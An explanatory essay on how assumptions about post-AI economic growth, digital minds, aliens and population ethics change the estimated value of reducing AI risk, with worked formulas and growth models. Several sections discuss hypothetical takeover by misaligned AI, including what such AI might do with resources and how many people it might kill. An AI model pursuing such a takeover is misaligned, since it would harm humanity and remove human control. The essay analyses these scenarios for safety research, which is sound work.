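# How assumptions about growth after advanced AI change the estimated value of reducing AI risk

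## How the value of reducing AI risk is calculated

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Comparing it with other ways of doing good, such as handing out malaria nets, requires an estimate of how much good it does. This is usually calculated by multiplying how much the work raises the chance that things go well by how much is at stake. People argue a great deal about the chance, but estimates of the stakes vary far more, by a factor of ten billion in one well-known paper, because they depend on what the world would be like after a successful transition to advanced AI. The economy might grow many times faster than it does now, minds that run on computers might outnumber people, and our descendants might settle space early, late or never.

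### The basic terms

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of five lives. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) rank options this way to argue that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. Controversially, this method values a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives the same as saving one life for certain. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on treating very small probabilities this way.

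The AI transition is the period in which AI comes to do most of the work, including research, that people do now. It succeeds if it passes without an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and otherwise it fails. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys nearly all the value the future could have had. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) lists outcomes that leave people alive but are still about as bad as extinction, such as a totalitarian regime using advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, or a nuclear war permanently reducing the survivors to subsistence. She also points out that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster, from an impartial point of view, if the beings that replace us are intelligent and sentient too. Here, extinction caused by AI counts as a failure whatever follows it, and the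 value of what follows must be estimated separately.

Deciding whose welfare to include in the sum requires population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with actions that change who exists. On the total view, additional good lives make the world better. The textbook chapter *Population Ethics* writes the value of a population as N × Q, the number of individuals times their average quality of life, so the loss from extinction includes every good life that people would otherwise have gone on to live. The best-known objection is that, on this view, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion." This objection matters for AI estimates because the largest ones depend on enormous numbers of minds.

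Person-affecting views count only effects on people who will exist anyway. Jan Narveson's slogan was that we favour "making people happy, but [are] neutral about making happy people". On such a view, the stakes are limited to roughly how the transition to advanced AI affects the eight billion or so people now alive and anyone who will be born regardless. Greaves finds it unclear what these views imply about extinction, though someone who holds one can still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill assume the total view in their calculations and argue that their case still holds under several departures from it.

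### The formula and its three terms

Let p be the survival probability, the chance that the AI transition succeeds. Let Vs (value given success) be the expected value of the whole future if it succeeds, and Vf (value given failure) the expected value of the whole future if it fails. Then

EV = p·Vs + (1 − p)·Vf

A convenient unit for these values is v, the value of the present century.

Safety work can change p, Vs and Vf. Suppose it changes them by Δp, ΔVs and ΔVf. The expected value becomes (p + Δp)·(Vs + ΔVs) + (1 − p − Δp)·(Vf + ΔVf). Multiply that out, subtract the original p·Vs + (1 − p)·Vf, and the gain from the work is

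Gain = Δp·(Vs − Vf) + (p + Δp)·ΔVs + (1 − p − Δp)·ΔVf

The term Δp·(Vs − Vf) is the value of turning some failures into successes. Vf is subtracted because a failed future might still have had some value, which is lost when a success replaces it. The term (p + Δp)·ΔVs is the change in the value of successful futures, multiplied by the probability of success. It can be negative, for instance if the measures that prevent a catastrophe also concentrate power among very few people. The term (1 − p − Δp)·ΔVf is the change in the value of failed futures, multiplied by the probability of failure. It is positive if, for example, an AI system that takes over uses the world better than it would have without the work to reduce risk.

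As an invented example, take p = 0.9, Vs = 1,000v and Vf = 50v, and suppose a research programme raises p by 0.001, Vs by 1v and Vf by 2v. The increase in p adds 0.001 × (1,000v − 50v) = 0.95v. The increase in Vs adds 0.901 × 1v, or about 0.9v, and the increase in Vf adds 0.099 × 2v, or about 0.2v. In this example, making the futures in which we survive 0.1% more valuable is worth nearly as much as raising the probability of survival by 0.1 percentage points.

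Most people who publish estimates keep only Δp·Vs, which assumes that failure is worth nothing and that safety work changes only the odds. *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in a series by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the AI transition, describes trying to avoid roughly zero-value futures as one prevailing approach. A companion essay, *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), starts from the same weighted sum of survival and non-survival, then removes Vf by defining the value of non-survival as zero. It later acknowledges that a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero, and loosens the definition to "near-0".

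Greaves and MacAskill supply a worked example of Δp·Vs. They put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1%, which they consider highly conservative, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert at least 1% of those catastrophes. One per cent of 0.1% is 0.001%, so Δp is one in a hundred thousand. Spread over the billion dollars, that is one chance in a trillion for every $100. They then multiply by three different sizes of future:

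| Expected number of future lives | $100 is worth as much as saving |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | one trillion lives |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | one million lives |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 lives |

For comparison, they estimate that $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives. They say that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures, and Δp could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Even so, the estimates in the table differ only because they assume different numbers of future lives.

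### Ord's Simple Model

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, discusses a simple model in which the expected value of the future is A, the value of humanity reaching its full potential, multiplied by one minus the total risk of never reaching it. Toby Ord, the philosopher on whose work Sittler draws, calls this the "trivial model". Sittler objects that A is hard to grasp intuitively, that the model assigns no value to a civilisation that lasts a thousand centuries and then dies out, and that users may mistake the risk this century for the risk over all time. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises a similar confusion between cumulative risk and the risk in a single period. The distinction matters for AI risk because a world that survives the AI transition still faces later risks.

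Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, proposed a model that counts the later centuries one by one. Thomas Adamczewski developed it, and David Thorstad made it the starting point of an argument that reducing existential risk is worth less than many people suppose, first in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and then in *High risk, low reward*. Thorstad calls it the Simple Model. It has three assumptions:

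- every century of human existence has the same value, v;
- every century carries the same risk of existential catastrophe, r;
- every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which there is no more value.

The value of the world today, V, follows from a short argument. With probability 1 − r, humanity gets through this century. It then has the century's value, v, and stands at the start of the next century in exactly its present position, with a future worth V ahead of it. So V = (1 − r)·(v + V), which rearranges to

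V = v·(1 − r)/r

Thorstad reaches the same result by summing the series v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ and so on. The world is worth 4v if the risk is 20% per century and 999v if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)·r, and leaves every later century alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f·r. Survival brings v + V, and adding v to v·(1 − r)/r gives v/r. The gain is therefore

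f·r × v/r = f·v

The r cancels. In the terms of the general formula, and if AI is the only source of risk this century, Δp is f·r, Vs is v/r, and Vf, ΔVs and ΔVf are all zero. Here is what halving the risk achieves at three levels of r:

| Risk per century (r) | Value given success (v/r) | Δp from halving this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | 10 points | 0.5v |
| 2% | 50v | 1 point | 0.5v |
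| 0.2% | 500v | 0.1 points | 0.5v |

Ord, quoted by Sittler, explains that there isn't much future to save when risk is high and there isn't much risk to remove when it is low, with "no sweet spot between these extremes". Eliminating all of this century's risk (f = 1) gains only one century's worth of value, which Ord called large but not overwhelming. A project that removed a trillionth of the risk would be worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad remarks that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. He reaches this conclusion without disputing expected value or the total view, so people who accept both can't dismiss it on ethical grounds.

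Thorstad considers the objection that safety work should be measured by the percentage points of risk it removes, not by the fraction. If a project removes a fixed number of points, Δp, its value on the Simple Model is Δp·v/r, so the same cut is worth a hundred times more when r, the risk per century, is 0.2% than when it is 20%. Ord and Sittler expect the last few points to be the hardest to remove, which favours using fractions. The dispute matters less for AI than it might seem, because estimators usually state Δp directly, as Greaves and MacAskill do, and then need to know only what to multiply it by.

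### Why the later centuries decide the answer

The cap of one century comes from assuming that, after success, no later century is better or safer than this one. By Sittler's arithmetic, at 1% risk per century, the first 69 centuries account for half of civilisation's expected duration, so the billions of years cited in arguments about the far future add little to the total.

In the Simple Model, the estimated value of AI safety spending depends heavily on the risk assumed for later centuries. The calculations here use Greaves and MacAskill's Δp and their figure of ten billion lives per century for an Earthbound civilisation. If every later century carries a 20% risk, success is worth 5v, or fifty billion lives, and $100 of AI safety spending is worth 0.05 lives. That is twice the figure for malaria nets, so a small error in Δp could reverse the ranking. If later centuries carry a 0.1% risk,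 the same $100 is worth ten lives, 400 times the figure for malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is a trillion lives per $100.

The Simple Model gives modest estimates, and getting larger ones requires assuming that later centuries will be more valuable or less dangerous. Thorstad examines models in which value grows from century to century. He also examines the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now and will soon fall to a very low level if we survive. Both are assumptions about what follows a successful AI transition, and neither changes Δp.

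The term Δp·Vs also understates the benefit when a cut in risk is lasting. Suppose that work done today lowers the risk in every century from now on by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Thorstad puts the gain at five-ninths of v, compared with a tenth of v when the cut applies to this century alone. In the three-term formula, the better odds of surviving this century account for 0.1v of his figure. The remaining 0.46v or so comes from ΔVs, because the surviving future is safer and so more valuable. An estimate that included only Δp·Vs would miss about four-fifths of the benefit.

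The model also uses time steps of a century. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a report that builds on Ord's framework, lists this among its limitations. This is a problem when the model is applied to AI, because an economic boom that began twenty years after the transition would fall within a single term of the sum and not be shown separately.

Suppose a safety project lowers the risk of failure by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in ten thousand, and failure is worth nothing. If Vs is 100v, which is what the Simple Model gives at 1% risk per century, the project is worth 0.01v, as much as one more year like the present ones. If Vs is a billion v, the same project is worth 100,000v. A billion v is not an extreme assumption in this literature, since Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate comes to a hundred trillion v at ten billion lives a century. If a society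 had to give up a tenth of this century's value to carry out the project, it should refuse in the first case, but in the second it would gain a million times what it gave up.

Anyone who wants a number therefore has to make a series of choices, in roughly this order:

1. whose welfare counts, and how far the work moves p;
2. what the future holds if the AI transition fails;
3. how fast the economy grows if it succeeds;
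4. how much extra welfare that growth brings;
5. how many digital minds (minds that run on computers and may have welfare) come to exist, and how much their welfare counts;
6. when space settlement begins, and how likely civilisation is to last that long;
7. whether the futures that safety work rescues are as good as the ones that would have survived anyway;
8. whether the work also changes how good the surviving futures are.

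## What the future holds if AI risk is not averted

The value of preventing a failure depends on the difference Vs − Vf, and assumptions about growth can affect both terms. Faster growth raises Vs, because a richer and larger surviving civilisation is worth more. It can also change Vf, because a world run by misaligned AI might grow just as fast, hold enormous numbers of digital minds and settle other star systems.

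Suppose that a safety project raises p by one percentage point and that success is worth 100v:

| Value given failure (Vf) | Vs − Vf | Gain from one point of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100v | 1v |
| 40v | 60v | 0.6v |
| 100v | 0 | 0 |
| −20v | 120v | 1.2v |

If faster growth makes success a thousand times more valuable, at 100,000v, and failed worlds are empty, the gain from reducing risk rises from 1v to 1,000v. If failed worlds grow too and are always worth 40% as much as successful ones, the gain rises from 0.6v to 600v. This 40% discount is small when estimates of the value of success (Vs) differ by a factor of ten billion. The value of failed worlds (Vf) makes a big difference only if it is nearly as high as Vs or far below zero.

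Vf is an average over very different outcomes, and here it covers every takeover by misaligned AI, even one that turns out well.

### Extinction with nothing after it

An AI system that killed everyone would normally still exist afterwards, which weakens the usual reason for setting Vf to zero, that failure means an empty planet. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), MacAskill distinguished human extinction, in which nobody of human descent is left, even as a copied brain, from total extinction, in which no intelligent life from Earth is left. A participant posting as finm put the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1%, partly because it is hard to think of an AI catastrophe that leaves no AI survivors. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point after which technologically capable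 intelligence never evolves again at 1% to 5%, and gave the example of an event that kills humans and most other mammals.

AI could still leave the planet empty if it killed us before it could maintain its own hardware, or if people used it as a weapon. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list misuse by a terrorist group among the most salient ways AI could end humanity.

An empty planet need not have a value of exactly zero. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* raises the possibility that the universe already contains a lot of suffering that our descendants could relieve. Extinction would leave that suffering in place, which is a reason to value extinction below zero relative to a future in which somebody helps. The main reason to value it above zero is that somebody else might use the resources we leave behind.

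### An expanding AI civilisation

If AI takes over and spreads, Vf depends heavily on whether its minds have welfare. MacAskill said in the debate that he put the chance of there being many conscious AIs after a takeover at 80% or more. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on AI development, expected a single dominant AI system that is not conscious and values nothing humans value, arguing that AI shares no evolutionary history or biology with us. David Manheim added that non-conscious systems would probably be simpler and more useful to build.

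In reply to Colbourn, finm brought up octopuses, which seem to be conscious even though their last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm. Either consciousness evolved more than once, or a very basic nervous system is enough for it. Colbourn accepted this as a fair point but still thought conscious AI successors unlikely. The example is decent evidence that consciousness doesn't require a brain descended from the same design as ours, but much weaker evidence that computers could be conscious, since octopuses have neurons too.

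Conscious AIs wouldn't necessarily make Vf positive, either, because their lives could be good, bad or close to neutral. Even a mostly happy AI civilisation might be worth very little compared with what was possible. MacAskill pointed out that if value is proportional to resources, plausibly only a tiny share of the ways of using them come close to the best one. An AI system pursuing some unrelated goal would be unlikely to use resources in one of those ways.

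Humans might also fall far short of the best feasible future, and the less value we expect our descendants to achieve, the less we lose if AI replaces them. Forethought classes a future as "near-0" if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100%. One of its illustrative figures for the expected value of a surviving future is only 1%. At that figure, an AI civilisation at the upper edge of "near-0" would be worth a tenth as much as a surviving future.

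This affects most AI safety work. MacAskill noted that such work mainly makes human-controlled futures more likely, and does less to ensure there is a future at all. Its value therefore depends on human-controlled futures being better than AI-controlled ones. For someone who expects the two to be equally good, the gain is zero, as in the third row of the table.

### People alive but without power

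A takeover might not kill everyone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which its author describes as low-effort and very speculative, offers the guess that about half of the people alive would die in expectation, and that literal human extinction has about a 25% chance. Most of that chance comes from industrial expansion, in which AI systems boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. The rest comes from AI systems that kill people to gain or keep power, and from AI systems whose goals include killing people.

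The main argument for human survival is that sparing physical humans would probably delay the AI systems' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources those systems could eventually reach. They might spare us because they care about us slightly, or because somebody else who cares offers them something in return. A commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy, so an AI system with only a slight preference for our survival would take the galaxy. The author replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up that share, just as people decline to kill others for a small gain. Nobody knows whether misaligned AI would have that kind of motivation.

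How much the survivors affect the difference between Vs and Vf depends on how large civilisation would have become if AI risk had been averted. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. If the survivors and their descendants had a billionth of that, there would be 10¹⁵ lives, or 100,000v at ten billion lives a century. This is far more than the value of the present century, but it is only a billionth of Vs, so it hardly changes the difference. If civilisation would have stayed on Earth, success might instead be worth 100v. Vf could then be close to 100v if AI rulers let billions of people live comfortably for just as long. In that case, losing control of the world would reduce welfare only slightly, and preventing it would be worth little on the total view.

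Cappelen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy as failures to survive. They exclude a mere loss of control, in which AI holds political power but people may still run their personal lives.

Survival matters much more on a person-affecting view. If a takeover would kill half of the eight billion people now alive, the expected toll is four billion deaths, so an estimate that assumes everyone dies is twice as high as it should be.

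### Outcomes worse than nothing

Vf is negative only if the future contains more bad than good. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* mentions two ways this could happen. An AI system might hurt people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them, or it might develop strange preferences about humans because they feature so heavily in its training. The author considers active motives to kill people unlikely, and thinks strange preferences would probably lead to futures much less bad than ones deliberately filled with suffering.

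Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker who took part in Tremlett's symposium, gives low priority to risks of vast suffering because he expects suffering to be a very small part of what our descendants do with their energy. He was less sure about the extremes, because the worst futures seemed really bad to him and the best ones not that great. His argument is also weaker for an AI civilisation, which might not care about suffering at all.

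Ethical views also matter here. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, sees no benefit in creating additional beings for the sake of their own good lives, but thinks preventing bad lives can still be good. On a strict version of this view, where good lives can't make up for bad ones, a vast civilisation with some miserable minds in it is worse than an empty planet, whether the civilisation is AI or human. The strict version therefore lowers both Vs and Vf and doesn't necessarily widen the gap between them.

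A small chance of a terrible outcome can cancel a large chance of a fairly good one. Suppose half of all failures lead to an AI civilisation worth 40v, a tenth lead to one worth −200v, and the rest lead to nothing. Then Vf is 20v − 20v = 0. So someone could reach the conventional estimate of zero without believing that any AI civilisation would be worth zero. Making the terrible outcomes rarer would then be valuable even if it never prevented a takeover.

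### Other life using the resources instead

If humanity disappears and no AI civilisation replaces it, other animals on Earth might evolve higher intelligence, or aliens might arrive. MacAskill and Philip Trammell, writing for Forethought, think it more likely than not that nonhuman life on Earth would develop a civilisation if *Homo sapiens* were the only species to die out. They think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if nobody from Earth did. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, was more doubtful that a second civilisation would arise on Earth. He finds it plausible that evolution doesn't tend to produce cultures that accumulate technology, in which case other lineages would be very unlikely to develop one if we died out.

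MacAskill and Trammell work out how aliens affect F, the expected value of a surviving future as a share of the best feasible one. Before aliens come into it, let f* be the value of the best feasible future and f the expected value. Let A be the fraction of our potential resources that aliens would use if we weren't there. The model assumes that the two civilisations split contested resources evenly, that in expectation they use them equally well, and that value is proportional to resources. Some of what we achieve then comes at the aliens' expense, so MacAskill and Trammell deduct fA/2 from both f and f*:

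F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

With f* = 1, f = 0.1 and A = 0.5, the deduction is 0.025. F is 0.075/0.975, or about 0.077, compared with 0.1 if there are no aliens.

This formula seems to understate the effect because it deducts what the aliens lose to us but not the half of the contested resources that we lose to them. Deducting both gives a numerator of 0.05 and a denominator of 0.725, so F is about 0.069.

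Replacement has opposite effects on different kinds of failure. Take Vs = 100v and A = 0.5 again, and count everything of value in the universe, whoever produces it:

| Outcome | Total value | Compared with an empty Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity succeeds and shares with aliens | 100v | +50v |
| Humanity dies out and leaves Earth empty | 50v | 0 |
| AI with worthless goals spreads and shares with aliens | 25v | −25v |

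Reducing the risk of empty extinction by one percentage point gains 0.5v, because aliens would have recovered half of the value. Reducing the risk of takeover by one point gains 0.75v, because the AI systems would have taken resources that aliens could have used well. If the AI systems kept the aliens out entirely, the gain would be 1v. Both columns give the same differences, so the choice of zero point doesn't matter as long as Vs and Vf are measured from the same one. Forethought describes the value of a takeover like this as "very negative" when measured from an Earth that never produced a civilisation. It then moves the zero point to the takeover, so that preventing one still counts as work on survival.

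### The 84% estimate

*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (Riché, 2025) gives a much higher estimate of replacement. The post is part of a series on the online forum LessWrong about two hypotheses from *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. The first is that space-faring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity does. The second is that they would produce about as much value as we would.

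The 84% figure covers only resources. Riché estimated it by measuring areas in pixels on a plot from an earlier simulation study by Tristan Cook, finding that about 16% of humanity's potential resources would go unused without us. A more conservative model by Lukas Finnveden gives 36% unused, or 64% recovered. Riché's rough allowance for stars burning out before other civilisations arrive lowers the 84% to 79%. The chance that Earth produces another civilisation would raise the figure again.

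Both the 64% and the 84% depend on evidential decision theory, which is disputed. Under this theory, an action's value depends on what it causes and also on what it is evidence for, including identical choices by exact copies of us elsewhere in a very large universe. Up to a point, such copies are more numerous in universes where civilisations are common, so those universes get more weight. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects matter, and universes where we are alone get more weight because we would have more to gain in them. Using causal decision theory, Riché finds the hypothesis about resources "mostly incorrect", with recovery likely below 50% on Cook's model and below 1% on Finnveden's.

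If other civilisations recovered 84% of the resources and used them as well as we would, empty extinction would be worth 84v, compared with 100v for success. Reducing its probability by one percentage point would then gain 0.16v. If they got only half as much value from each unit of resources, the gain would be 0.58v. The second hypothesis, that they would use resources as well as we would, therefore matters as much as the first, and the participants in Tremlett's symposium mostly attacked the second.

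John called the hypothesis implausible, because he can help steer humanity's future but not the aliens', and the best futures are far better than middling ones. Riché answered that the hypothesis is about the average value a civilisation produces, which we can't predict from its ancestry, and not about how much we can improve it. MacAskill objected that if we can raise or lower the value of our own future, it is arbitrary to say which of those values the aliens' future should match. He thought we could reasonably judge our prospects to be better or worse than a randomly chosen civilisation's. Riché conceded that this could matter if our actions have large and predictable effects, for instance if somebody is choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI, which is close to what many people in AI safety think they are influencing.

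John also asked whether releasing a misaligned AI system would be much like letting aliens take over. Riché said it would not, because an average alien civilisation has some chance of aligning its own AI, whereas a civilisation that produces a misaligned AI system has already failed to do so. The series therefore challenges the case for work on pandemics or nuclear war more than the case for work on AI takeover. MacAskill and Riché agreed that replacement would reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten.

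### If advanced AI is delayed or never built

The formula has no term for a world in which the AI transition never happens. Cappelen and colleagues suggest this could occur if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful or if humanity bans the research. They consider a period of a few thousand years, so a ban would have to last that long. It might cover only systems more powerful than today's, or all machine learning, or even programming languages. They doubt that a ban would be easy to reach, since developers are racing each other and each has a strong incentive to continue.

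In both cases humanity survives AI, but a world without the transition might have no explosive growth and few or no digital minds. Its value, V₀, is likely to be far from Vs if growth matters much. On the Simple Model, with a risk of 1% per century from other causes, V₀ is 99v. If p is 0.9 and failure is worth nothing, going ahead with the transition is worth 0.9 × Vs. That is 90v if Vs is 100v, so a permanent ban is better. But if Vs is 100,000v, going ahead is worth 90,000v, and a permanent ban would lose nearly all of that value. The ban would then be better only if p were below about 0.1%, or below about 17% if failure were worth −20,000v.

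The assumptions that make preventing an AI catastrophe look extremely valuable also imply that giving up advanced AI for good to prevent one would sacrifice an extremely large amount of value. An estimate for a campaign for a permanent ban should therefore use V₀ in place of Vs and subtract the value of the successful transitions that the ban would prevent.

A delay is different because the transition still happens and may go better. If ten more years of safety research raised p from 0.90 to 0.91, with Vs at 100,000v and Vf at zero, the gain would be 1,000v, minus any value lost by starting ten years later.

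## How fast the economy could grow after the AI transition

Success was worth 100v in some of the examples above and 100,000v in others. If value is proportional to output, an economy that stayed at today's size would take 100,000 centuries to produce 100,000v, while one a thousand times larger would take 100 centuries.

The case for expecting very fast growth starts with the fact that growth has sped up before. World output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900, though the early figures are very uncertain. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains the acceleration by a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, extra output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop ended around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children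 as their incomes rose. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. Sustaining that rate has taken an exponentially growing number of researchers, because each advance needs more research than the last.

AI that could do research and most other work would restore the feedback loop, because extra output can buy more computers even when it doesn't lead to more children. Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same threshold but measures growth from the highest output in any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

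### The growth equation

Erdil and Besiroglu write output, Y, as

Y = A·K^β

where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of everything that investment can add to, such as machines and computers. Doubling K multiplies output by 2^β. Technology improves at a rate that depends on research spending, I:

(1/A)·dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

The exponent λ is below 1 if doubling research effort in a given year produces less than twice the progress. The exponent φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

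Suppose research spending doubles and stays there. Progress speeds up by a factor of 2^λ, then slows as the easier ideas run out, and it is back to its old rate once A is 2^(λ/φ) times higher than it would otherwise have been. If society doubles both its research spending and its capital, output therefore ends up 2^(λ/φ + β) times as high. Call that exponent c. If c is above 1, doubling the inputs more than doubles output, which pays for more than another doubling of the inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise the resulting path as dY/dt ∝ Y^c, so the growth rate is proportional to Y^(c − 1):

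| λ/φ + β | What happens to growth |
|---|---|
| above 1 | it speeds up as the economy gets bigger |
| exactly 1 | it stays steady |
| below 1 | it fades |

For the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, based on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so doubling research eventually improves technology by about 25%. They give labour a weight of 0.7 in production. Because investment can't add workers at present, this leaves about 0.3 for β, so c is about 0.62 and growth would fade if the number of workers stopped rising. Once AI can do all the work, investment adds workers too. Doubling the number of factories, farms and workers should then double output, which would make β equal to 1 and c about 1.32. Any β above 0.68 would make growth accelerate.

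Even without better technology, growth could be very fast for a while if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware to replace one worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, if matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second. Output could then grow by 30% a year if society invested about a fifth of it, a normal rate in Western countries. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, the cost is $150,000 and society would have to invest everything it produced. But hardware prices had been halving roughly every two and a half years, and at that pace they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out robots, which many jobs would require.

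### What the models predict

The most detailed model is *GATE* (2025), which the research institute Epoch AI built and put online, where anyone can try their own assumptions. In the model, investment in chips and research raises "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supports more digital workers, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. The model also includes the cost of expanding quickly, limits on energy, and bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't yet do. The large economic gains still arrive over roughly a decade, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*.

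In the default scenario, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which the economists hosting the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* found hard to believe. This growth depends on enormous investment, because the model calculates what a planner would do to maximise people's consumption over time. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* explains that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, since automating all work would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion a year that the world pays its workers. The five largest cloud computing companies made about $380 billion of capital investments that year, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. Even if all of that went on AI, the planner would have invested about 65 times as much, so 23% was never a realistic forecast for 2027. It is better evidence of how fast the economy could grow if societies invested as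 much as the planner would.

*GATE* also assumes that AI systems without bodies can replace human labour in every task, though Epoch AI acknowledges that they would probably need equipment such as robots. On the other hand, progress in technologies other than AI would make growth faster, and the model leaves it out.

Forethought has studied how fast the physical economy could grow in what it calls an industrial explosion, where robots build factories that build more robots. Its paper *How fast is post-AGI growth?* discusses an estimate based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The estimate assumes that labour is free and uses these tables to calculate how quickly the economy could make a second copy of its machines and buildings. This would take about a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, which means growth of about 100%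 a year.

Robot production is a long way from that. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, output across all types of robot grows by an average of 26% a year, doubling about every three years. Factories made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but that number had been doubling every six months. At that pace, production would reach 500,000 a year in two and a half years, about the most that today's suppliers of precision gears could support. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. Making these robots still requires human engineers and factory workers, so growth in their production doesn't yet show how fast a self-reproducing economy could expand.

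Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect growth in a fully automated economy to rise towards the rate at which the world accumulates computing hardware, which they put at 20–30% a year. This requires machines to substitute for people well enough that adding more machines keeps raising output. They also assume that energy won't be a bottleneck, and they rule out the infinite output in finite time that some growth equations imply.

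Other estimates and assumptions are lower. Chad Jones of Stanford assumes growth of 10% a year in a thought experiment in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In a model that Windfall Trust summarises, AI brings up to two sudden productivity booms, and average growth rises from 2% to 7%. RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran many simulations of a world where AI only assists people and one where it can replace them completely. Annual growth was higher in the second world by an average of 3.8 percentage points (median 2.6). RAND presents this as an upper bound on the economic benefit, which is hard to reconcile with growth of 20% or more.

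### What could keep growth slower

The objection with the most support in economics is that a few tasks AI can't do would limit how fast the whole economy grows. If AI makes software almost free but houses still need human builders, most spending shifts to houses, and growth depends on how fast people can build them. People might also refuse AI in some jobs, just as they still pay to watch human chess players who would lose to a computer. Unreliable or misaligned AI would also slow growth if humans had to check its work.

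Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much growth this would allow. Let f be the share of tasks that AI can't do cheaply, and let ρ, a negative number, measure how much a shortage of one kind of work limits total output, with more negative values meaning tighter limits. If AI makes every other task almost free, and people move into the tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of f^((1 − ρ)/ρ). With f at 10% and ρ at −1, output rises a hundredfold. With f at 25% and ρ at −2, values they consider pessimistic, it rises eightfold.

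The argument makes a large rise in output plausible even if bottlenecks persist, but it doesn't establish how quickly the rise would happen. An eightfold increase would mean growth of about 30% a year if it took eight years, but only about 7% a year if it took thirty. In either case, growth slows again once AI has taken over everything it can do. The formula also assumes a practically unlimited supply of AI labour, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computers in the world in 2023 could run the equivalent of at most 100 million human workers.

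Automation might also take a long time. A ten-thousandfold increase spread evenly over eighty years is growth of only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the longest plausible gap between AI first having a noticeable effect on growth and AI doing everything is about thirty to forty years. They add that growth would be concentrated near the end, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Their reply assumes that those tasks can be automated, and robotics might take much longer than automating office work.

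Physical resources also limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. That leaves room for output to grow roughly a hundredfold with no improvement in efficiency, which would take about eighteen years at 30% a year. But factories and power stations take time to build. China's economy, in one of the fastest expansions in history, sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, half the rate that explosive growth would require. China could copy technology that already existed elsewhere, but it didn't have AI workers to help build.

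Governments could slow growth by restricting large training runs or requiring human supervision. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that every government would maintain such rules for decades, given the wealth and military power at stake. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and machines from being exported, but smugglers got around the bans and Parliament repealed them by the 1840s. Public opposition has had some effect on AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from *The Economist* that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion were cancelled over three years. That sum is less than a quarter of what the five largest cloud companies invested in 2025 alone.

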